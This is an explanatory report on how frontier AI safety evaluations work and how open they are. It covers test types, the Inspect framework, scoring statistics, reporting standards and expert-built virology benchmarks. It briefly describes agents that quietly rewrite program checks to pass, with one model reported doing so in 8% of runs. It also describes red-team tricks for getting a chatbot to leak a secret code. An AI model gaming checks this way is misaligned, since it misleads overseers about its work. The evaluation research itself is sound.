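# Open research and work with domain experts in frontier AI safety evaluation

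## What is a frontier AI safety evaluation, and what can be open about it?

A frontier AI safety evaluation tests whether one of the most capable AI models of its time could cause serious harm. Testers examine what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what a determined person can make it do. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, break-ins to computer networks, and AI agents (models that carry out long chains of actions with software tools) working against the people who run them. The company that trains the model, called the developer, uses the results to decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. Outside organisations, governments and scientists also take part, which raises the question of how much of the work anyone else can see or check.

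The set of AI systems called "frontier" changes over time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use the term for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it picks systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. It concedes that this guide could miss other risky systems.

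These models are hard to test because they have so many possible uses. The maker of a medical device can list the device's intended uses and test it against them. A general-purpose model has no such short list, and methods for foreseeing its misuse "remain immature", according to Ziosi and colleagues. Tests also measure danger only indirectly. Testers can't carry out a biological attack to learn whether a model would help, so they measure whether it gives correct laboratory information, for example, or shortens the time a volunteer needs to draw up a plan. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these measures imperfect proxies.

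### The main kinds of test

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare many models on equal terms. The format of the questions matters, even in a harmless geography quiz. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) asks readers for the capital of Laos, then asks again with four options, London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the open question will pass the multiple-choice one. Likewise, a model's high score on multiple-choice questions shows that it can pick the right option, which is weaker evidence than producing the answer unaided.

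Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model fail or cause harm. If a shop instructs its chatbot never to reveal a discount code, a red team might pose as the manager, ask for a poem with the code in it, or request the code one letter at a time. Red teaming is good at finding problems that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark, but poor at counting them, because human effort is expensive and, in AISI's experience, testers usually run each scenario only once.

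In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only ordinary resources such as web search, then set both the same task. If 14 of 20 beginners with the model can repair a bicycle's gears, against 9 of 20 without it, the estimated uplift is 25 percentage points. The comparison matters because a model may give excellent instructions that participants could also have found with a search engine. Such studies are slow, and differences between participants in skill or even mood can make the result less precise.

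Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when it has a choice. For example, an agent that must make a faulty program pass its checks can repair the program or quietly rewrite the checks, and the tester records how often it cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes such a measure, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A fixed set of scenarios can only cover behaviour that someone has already thought of. According to *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, therefore combines such sets with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who look for bad behaviour.

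Tests of safeguards check the protections that a developer has put around a model, mainly its refusals. A model that refuses everything would be safe but useless, so a good test penalises needless refusals as well as harmful answers. For example, a model should decline to help a burglar but still explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, presents an index based on this principle. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

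The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes tests of a model's capabilities from tests of its safeguards. Testers look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability in the model before the developer adds guardrails, then test the version with guardrails to see how well they work. A tester who confuses the two may record a refusal as an inability, and no one will discover the mistake until someone gets past the refusal.

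Developers do not all use the term "safety evaluation" the same way. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not for tests of specific capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum includes both. A newer model can be safer than its predecessor in Anthropic's sense, because it behaves better, but more dangerous if someone removes its safeguards.

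### From a feared harm to a release decision

AISI's work on cyberattacks shows how an evaluation runs from start to finish. The concern is that a model could break into an organisation's network with little or no human help. The institute begins with risk modelling, which maps the path from a capability, such as coding skill, to real damage, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. This often requires highly sensitive information about how attackers work, which a state body is well placed to use.

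Many of AISI's tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must find a hidden item in a target computer system. A program can mark them, because finding the flag proves success. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises in spring 2026, a level at which no model had completed a task before April 2025. But each exercise tests one skill in isolation, and a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. That estimate helps readers judge the difficulty, but it is less reliable than an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists who have done the tasks.

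Then the testers try to get the best performance the model is capable of, which the field calls elicitation. They vary the instructions, add tools, train the model further on similar problems, or switch off its refusals. They also choose the harness, the software that gives the model its task and carries out its commands. OpenAI has observed that a harness that remembers earlier steps and retries failed ones may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler set-up. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Tuning the methods on the same tasks that are later scored has the opposite effect, overstating the model's ability, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

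On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The institute counts steps as well as takeovers to measure how close a model is to a threshold it has not yet crossed. Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test may also well have understated what the model could do, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and performance was still climbing when that budget ran out.

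Scoring is harder when a task has no flag. For open-ended written answers, domain experts (specialists in the field where the harm would occur, such as virologists) write a marking guide, and a second AI model applies it. Human experts also mark a sample of the answers so that the institute can calibrate the automatic marks.

The developer makes the final decision about release. Anthropic chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In the system card, the document that accompanies a release, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason. That judgement rests on the whole body of evidence, so the decision should not be attributed to AISI's test alone. A few months later, Anthropic made two versions of its next model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block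 high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners.

People disagree about whether the Mythos results justified so much caution. Epoch AI, a research group, reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without catastrophe. "The Last Ones" was also a small, weakly defended network, though this objection is now much weaker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation that the institute built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. This does not show how they would perform with safeguards on, which matters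 more for ordinary public use.

Third-party evaluators, which are neither part of the developer nor owned by it, can take part in almost any of these steps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three roles for outsiders. Independent laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model. Reviewers check the company's methods where repeating an experiment would take infrastructure that few others have. Subject specialists try the model on problems from their own work and rate how helpful it is. All of them have limited time because a release date is often close. AISI plans for this with three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, then one to two weeks of closer manual work if those give cause for concern, then several weeks of full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The risk is a false negative in the first tier,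 which AISI lists among its open questions.

### Five things that can be open or closed

At least five parts of an evaluation can be open or closed independently, though people often describe the whole evaluation as simply open or secret.

| Part of the evaluation | Open if outsiders can | A common reason to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Method and code | read the procedure and run the software | a developer could tune its model to the test |
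| Test data | read the questions, answers and marking guides | later models could learn the answers, or the items could help an attacker |
| Results | see the scores, with the models named | commercial secrecy or national security |
| Access to the model | test it themselves, if necessary without its safeguards | misuse or theft of an unprotected model |
| Participation | join in as testers or task writers | sensitive material calls for vetted people |

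Gray Swan's tracker is open in some of these respects but not all. The company publishes its method and every result for each model. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, which covers 54 models, the chance of a break within one attempt was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Participation is also partly open, because the attacks come from public red-teaming competitions. The company keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of new models' training data. Readers can therefore compare models but cannot check whether the items were realistic or whether the scorer marked them correctly.

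Other evaluations make different parts public. AISI gives away Inspect, the software framework in which it writes its tests, but does not want to reveal its full testing methodology to developers. In 2024 it published results for several language models without naming them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited this as an example of opaque testing, and added that the wider research community could not corroborate what private evaluators had found before releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on behalf of the nonprofit evaluator METR, is a public assessment of an internal company document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. It redacted nothing, but readers still have to trust METR's account of a document that only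 the company and its reviewers have seen in its internal form.

### A short history

Developers arranged the first outside tests themselves. OpenAI recruited specialists in 2022 to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and it has since given outside laboratories early versions of its models. Some people in the field thought this gave the companies too much control. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead METR, told TIME that she left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing evaluations.

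Governments followed with their own testing institutes. The UK institute has been building its testing team since November 2023, and the United States set up an institute whose mandate included tests before release. An early member of the US institute's staff recalled on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and security publication, that other countries then founded theirs. An international network now links the institutes. Shared tools also appeared in 2024. The UK institute released Inspect, and in November Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford University ran 24 models through the same five safety benchmarks. They did so because researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024.

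In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that safety testing still depended on companies working voluntarily with outsiders. In September, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed this step but warned that it may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on real decisions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The company argued that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine it in private and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI began its first phase of embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and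 Goodfire.

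## Which tools and reporting rules do evaluators share?

Two organisations can give the same model the same questions and publish different scores. One may allow three attempts where the other allows one, or they may word the instructions differently. Evaluators have responded by sharing software, so that a test runs the same way for everyone, and by writing rules on what a report should disclose, so that readers can see how the evaluator ran the test.

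### How Inspect runs a test

AISI released Inspect, its AI safety evaluations platform, in May 2024 under an open-source licence, so anyone can use and adapt the code for free. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), it was the first such platform led by a state-backed body to be released.

A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three components. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for marking). The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the prompt once and collects the reply, while others add instructions, make the model criticise its own draft, or give it tools. The scorer marks the final answer against the target. Inspect saves a log of the whole run to a folder on the tester's computer.

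UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a test whose only question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The prompt requests only the answer, but lets the model reply NEED_HINT if it is stuck. The dataset holds the target answer, "Canberra", and a hint that the city starts with C and is not Sydney or Melbourne. The solver sends the question to the model. If the reply is NEED_HINT, the solver adds the hint to the conversation and calls the model again. The scorer then checks whether the final reply matches "Canberra".

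A model that can answer unaided and a model that needs the hint both get full marks. A tester can tell them apart only from the log, which contains the conversation as well as the score. To measure unaided knowledge, the tester would have to remove the hint from the solver, which would make it a different test even though the question and answer key stayed the same.

Evaluators can use the same parts to test for dangerous abilities. In the tutorial's capture-the-flag example, the solver is an agent that can type commands and run programs on an isolated machine, and the scorer looks for the flag in its answer. The agent may submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages. Raising either limit could raise the score, so readers need to know both. When a model marks free-text answers, Inspect uses the model under test as the marker unless the tester names another, which is convenient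 for a trial run but hard to defend in a published result.

Testers can switch models in Inspect by changing one part of one command. This makes models easy to compare, which helps to explain why other evaluators have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR has built its evaluation platform on it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

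The Playbook, which AISI published in June 2026, covers what a team needs to evaluate a frontier model besides the test itself. This includes a safe place to run code the model writes, a way to log and pay for calls to several companies' models, and computers large enough to host models whose weights are public. Each team has tended to build these from scratch. The institute sorts its own solutions into five layers. Evaluate is Inspect and the practices around it, Isolate matches the containment to the risk of the work, Connect manages calls to model providers, Run is the researcher's working platform, and Scale supplies supercomputer capacity for the largest open-weight models. Users can adopt one layer or all five, and the institute has released the underlying code where it can. The Playbook therefore makes it easier to become an evaluator, though a newcomer would still need access to the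 models.

### What the maintainers of Inspect Evals learned

An evaluation framework such as Inspect does not supply the test questions. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire, the creator of Inspect, explained that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left nobody to review it. Inspect Evals, launched later in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, is a shared collection of ready-made tests. It had more than 70 tests by mid-2025 and now has over 200.

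Three of its maintainers, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), described their first eight months of work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. Much of it was converting published benchmarks to run in Inspect, and many of the difficulties arose because the publications left out details or came with faulty code. Volunteers worked in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. They had to write a plan and have it reviewed before writing any code, and they checked each other's work in pairs. Automatic tests caught some errors. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the tasks, because a failure caused by a broken tool looks the same in the final score as one caused by an incapable model.

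The main check on a finished conversion was to run a frontier model on it and see whether the result came within 5% of the original. Larger gaps were "fairly common" because the original researchers had not published exact settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's replies are). The check is also imprecise because, to save money, contributors often ran it on a random 10–20% of the questions or spent at most $100. On 100 random questions, a model that would score 80% in the long run lands more than five points away about one time in six by chance, so the check will fail some correct conversions and pass some faulty ones.

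Running the questions again reduces this noise, up to a point. To decide how many runs to do, the maintainers test 100 random questions ten times each. They then compare the average variance of a question's score from run to run with the variance between the average scores of different questions. Running each question K times divides only the run-to-run variance by K, and K is large enough once the result is small compared with the variance between questions.

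Suppose a model averages 80% on 100 questions, with a variance of 0.04 between runs and 0.12 between questions. With one run, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 percentage points. Averaging four runs lowers it to 3.6 points, but further runs can't lower it below about 3.5. After the first few runs, the money is better spent on more questions.

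That calculation treats the 100 questions as a sample from a larger subject, such as virology. If the tester cares only about those particular questions, the variance between them does not count towards the standard error, which is then 2.0 points with one run and 1.0 with four. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all questions of that kind "generalized accuracy". NIST's statisticians analysed 22 models and found that some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The wider population usually matters more for a safety evaluation, because attackers will not limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

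### Is a score of 87 better than a score of 83?

Suppose model A answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 87. The 95% confidence intervals are about 74% to 89% for A and 79% to 92% for B. These intervals overlap heavily, but overlap is a poor test of whether two scores differ, so the tester should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or 3.8 points, for A and √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or 3.4 points, for B. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(3.8² + 3.4²), or about 5.0 points. The 95% interval is the observed difference of 4 points plus or minus 1.96 × 5.0, or about −6 to +14 points, so B could be far better than A or somewhat worse.

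But the results are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. A hard question is likely to defeat both of them. Comparing the answers question by question removes this shared difficulty, and Abbas and colleagues recommend it for that reason. Suppose the answers fall out like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 82 | 1 |
| A wrong | 5 | 12 |

The models disagree on only six questions. Each question scores +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if they agree. The average is still 4 points in B's favour, but the standard deviation of these differences is about 0.24, so the standard error is 0.24/√100, or 2.4 points, less than half the earlier figure. The interval now runs from about −1 to +9, which still includes zero, so 100 questions are too few to tell which model is better, even with the better method.

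With 500 questions and the same pattern of answers, the independent calculation gives an interval from about −0.4 to +8.4 points, and the paired one gives roughly +2 to +6. The first tester would report no clear difference and the second would report that B is better, from identical data. Pairing helps less when the models fail on different questions. If A alone were right on 13 of the 100 questions and B alone on 17, the paired standard error would be 5.5 points, slightly larger than the independent calculation gives.

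To do the paired calculation, a reader needs the results for each question, not just a published average. To supply these without revealing a sensitive test, a developer could number the questions and list which ones each model got right.

### What the official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), a summary in a trade publication, highlights the draft's warning that internet access may let a model look up the answers. The draft also recommends giving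 confidence intervals and not generalising results beyond what the test covered.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published its own guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking. It closely follows the first two parts of the NIST draft, borrows its design principles (comparability, realism and control of costs), and refers readers to that draft for detail. Most of what it adds is advice on elicitation.

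The network wants evaluators to first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They should then read the questions in each candidate benchmark where they can, and discard benchmarks on which all the strong models already score near the top. During the test, they should record every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also record which company hosted the model, because the same model can vary in quality between providers. If an AI model marks the answers, people should also mark a sample as a check. Evaluators should keep complete logs and read some of them, looking for cheating or signs that a model could detect it was being tested.

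The most specific rule is that evaluators should divide a benchmark into three groups of questions: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the last group until the tuning is done. AISI also keeps tuning and testing apart to avoid inflated scores, but the split makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the final score might be based on about 45, and a score of 80% would then have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions in the first two groups is what usually matters. For the small, costly benchmarks common in biology, an evaluator may do better to tune on a different benchmark.

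The guidance covers only a small part of frontier safety testing. The network leaves out red teaming and other tests of safeguards, tests of tendencies, uplift studies and assessments that need domain experts. It also excludes agents, although it notes that much of the advice applies to them and points to other documents. The guidance does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, so it gives evaluators no agreed method for deciding whether a score is dangerous.

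Some of these gaps reflect disagreement. When members met in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed that report templates were useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They also did not settle what evaluators with little money should do first, and the July guidance does not settle that either.

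Outside researchers also think the advice calls for too little measurement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy hides how reliable an agent is. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same tasks every time, which lets its users plan around the failures, or it may fail unpredictably. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that accuracy had risen steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only marginally. Reliability may matter less for misuse, since an attacker who can try again may need only one success.

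### STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers' model reports, also called system cards, should describe benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and marked, elicitation, the model's results, human or other comparison scores, and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

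One criterion requires a developer, at minimum, to state whether a test result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a worrying ability. For full credit, the developer must give the relevant score ranges, justify them, and say whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work, but a model that scores above 60% may or may not have the skill and needs further testing. Unless the developer explains how to interpret the scores, a reader who sees a score of 70% cannot tell whether the developer should be worried.

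The information has to be in the model report itself. If the paper introducing a benchmark gives expert scores and the developer does not repeat them, the developer gets no credit. The developer may leave out details too sensitive to publish if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could receive full marks for candidly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. This limit is sensible, because readers can spot a bad test only if the report describes it properly.

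In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of the standard's creators applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). For their best-described tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, which suggests that the developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report printed a sample question, gave full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

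The omissions could hide important differences between models. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the research group SecureBio, and reported 59%, the same as for its earlier model o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models on its harder, recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have been unable to show this improvement, and a reader who saw only its scores would conclude that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

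The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor, however, because the experts took the harder version of the test.

All three graded reports predate the standard, so the grades show what developers reported before the checklist existed. The graders had helped write the standard, though they sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so typical practice was probably worse. Developers have released many models since, and the grades may no longer describe their reporting.

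More recent data on ordinary benchmarks suggest that incomplete reporting is still the norm. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a public database of published results, shows that 78% of those results leave out at least one item of the set-up, most often the limit on output length. Its builders also belong to Every Eval Ever, a project that converts scores from many sources into a single format and holds about 230,000 of them, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. A common format makes gaps and contradictions easier to find, but it can't recover settings that nobody recorded. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* concludes that even within one table of coding results, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, only the figures for two earlier Claude models are comparable with each other.

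### When everyone runs the same flawed test

Shared tools make results comparable by removing accidental differences between testers, but they don't correct errors in the test itself. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, and every laboratory that runs the test gets the same score. The check that Inspect Evals uses makes this worse in one respect, because it compares each conversion with the original benchmark and therefore passes a faithful copy of a faulty one. Repeating the test only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong score.

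The error may not affect all models equally. On the five faulty questions, a strong model that finds the true answer loses marks, while a weaker model that makes the same mistake as the question writer gains them. The test could then rank two models in the wrong order, or make a dangerous model look less capable than it is.

The Princeton University researchers found that τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, marked correct solutions to some tasks as failures. An agent that solved such a task and was confident it had done so was therefore counted as overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent appeared better at predicting its own success. Evaluators using the full test would all have underestimated this ability in nearly every agent, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

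Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection can become a single point of failure or lead the field to neglect abilities that its tests miss. But if each organisation writes its own version of a test, each version will have different bugs and fewer people looking for them. When a test is public, one person who finds a mistake can correct it for everybody. The correction changes the scores, so evaluators need to label versions clearly, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises, and rerun old models before comparing them with new ones.

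Relying on one shared benchmark is a reasonable trade-off for everyday comparisons of models. But a decision to release a model that might help someone make a weapon needs at least one other test, with different authors, questions and marking methods, so that the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

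## What do domain experts contribute to a safety test?

A machine-learning researcher can run a virology test correctly, but it takes a virologist to spot errors in the answer key. Safety tests also need specialists to describe how an attack might realistically unfold, write questions whose answers are not in textbooks, provide human scores for comparison, mark long answers, and judge what a score means for risk. The best-documented case is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the set of laboratory troubleshooting problems on which OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

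### Describing a realistic threat

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and where along that route an AI model could help. Strait, Anwar and colleagues consider a sound threat model necessary for determining whether AI could increase biological risk. Specialists improve threat models because they know where people get stuck. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance. An outsider might instead assume that the hard part of growing a virus is finding instructions.

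*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier tests asked unconnected questions, ignored differences in skill between attackers, and left out the parts of an attack that are not biology. Its framework starts from a whole bacterial attack and divides it into nine broad categories, then into smaller tasks, and then into the questions an attacker would need to answer. The resulting dataset has 1,010 open-ended prompts that an ordinary web search can't easily answer. Because every prompt belongs to a part of the attack, a developer can see where its model would help an attacker most. In a pilot on one openly available model, the risk was similar across the categories, so the paper recommends improving safeguards for all of them.

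*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, recommends designing each task to match one step on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole path. It also recommends drawing on past bioterrorist attempts and on what new technology may make possible. Past attempts are few, however, and an attacker may take a route that no specialist has written down.

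### Writing questions and checking them

SecureBio found many of its question writers at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, because the project was hard to explain in a cold email. It accepted virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, so some doctoral students would qualify, but the average was almost six years. The group reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says 57 virologists helped develop the test, without explaining the difference.

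Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A harmless equivalent would be a picture of a collapsed loaf, the recipe the baker followed, and a list of possible remedies. A cookbook may not cover that particular failure, but an experienced baker has probably seen it.

Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio also had non-experts attempt the questions using web search, and removed those they could answer. Expert review can catch wrong answers, while the non-expert attempts catch questions whose answers are too easy to find. After both checks, 322 questions remained, fewer than two-thirds of those submitted, and 221 of them included an image. SecureBio also excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

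Even after this review, SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the answer key. Now that models outscore most virologists, it is less safe to assume that the models are wrong, as was sensible when they were weak.

Psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and traits, offers a way to find suspect questions. For each question, the tester checks whether people who got it right scored higher on the rest of the test than people who got it wrong, as they should on a good question. If strong test-takers keep missing a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. This method only identifies questions that need checking, so specialists still have to determine the correct answer, by experiment if necessary.

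This work is expensive. METR estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Some of the money comes from the industry that the tests are meant to check. The Frontier Model Forum supported both the VCT and the bacterial framework through its work with the AI Safety Fund, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. There might be fewer expert-written tests without such support, but it gives outsiders a reason to want independent checks of the questions.

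### Setting an expert baseline

Domain experts provide a human baseline, which readers need to interpret a model's score. For its virology test, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in their stated specialties, so that models would be compared with people at their best. The virologists could use the internet, as noted in *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI reasoning across the sciences. They averaged 22.1%. When the test came out in 2025, o3 scored 43.8% overall and outscored 94% of the virologists on their own question sets.

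Models have improved since. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to score higher than every virologist who had taken the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did so when SecureBio tested a pre-release version in April 2026. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. More recent scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the developer Reflection compared its Beam model with 12 others whose weights are public.

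| Test-taker | Version of the test | Score | Virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists in their own specialties | original, 322 questions | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | original | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | original | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | original | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | original | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | original | about 54% | all |
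| Experts | revised, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% | – |
| Beam | revised, text only | 52% | not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | revised, text only | 56.4% | not reported |

The last three rows can't be compared directly with the others. Reflection used a revised test of 279 questions and left out the 172 that need an image, so GLM-5.2's higher score does not show that it is better at virology than GPT-5.6 Sol. The text-only results do show that models anyone can download now score more than twice as high as the experts.

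The experts' low scores come partly from the marking. Each question in the revised version has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every correct one and no others. Suppose a question has six statements and each judgement is independent. A person who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22.5% of questions right (0.78⁶), and a model that judges 87% correctly will get about 43% right. A nine-point gap in judging statements therefore becomes a gap of about 21 points in the score, so "twice as good as the experts" is a better description of the scores than of the underlying skill.

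The test also rewards knowledge of what specialists agree on, because every answer is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at finding this consensus than it had expected. It suspects that models do well because their training data contain the views of many specialists. A researcher whose experiment failed would ask colleagues, so a group of virologists might be a fairer comparison than an individual. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) recorded a grant of $37,000 to measure how a group of experts performs on the test.

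Because experts are scarce, each one usually answers only a subset of the questions, and a small subset gives a noisy baseline score. On World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of very rare knowledge, one expert outscored GPT-5.5 on the same questions but had answered only two.

An expert baseline may also be measured only after a model has passed it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but SecureBio discovered this only when it ran older models on the finished test. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in November 2022 and April 2025. SecureBio now keeps a public dashboard where readers can follow such progress, with all scores computed using the same settings.

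### Marking long answers

Domain experts can define what counts as a good answer when a test asks for written responses. For World-Class Biology, experts wrote a marking guide for each of the 96 questions, listing what an answer must contain and which errors it must not contain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, while biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14%.

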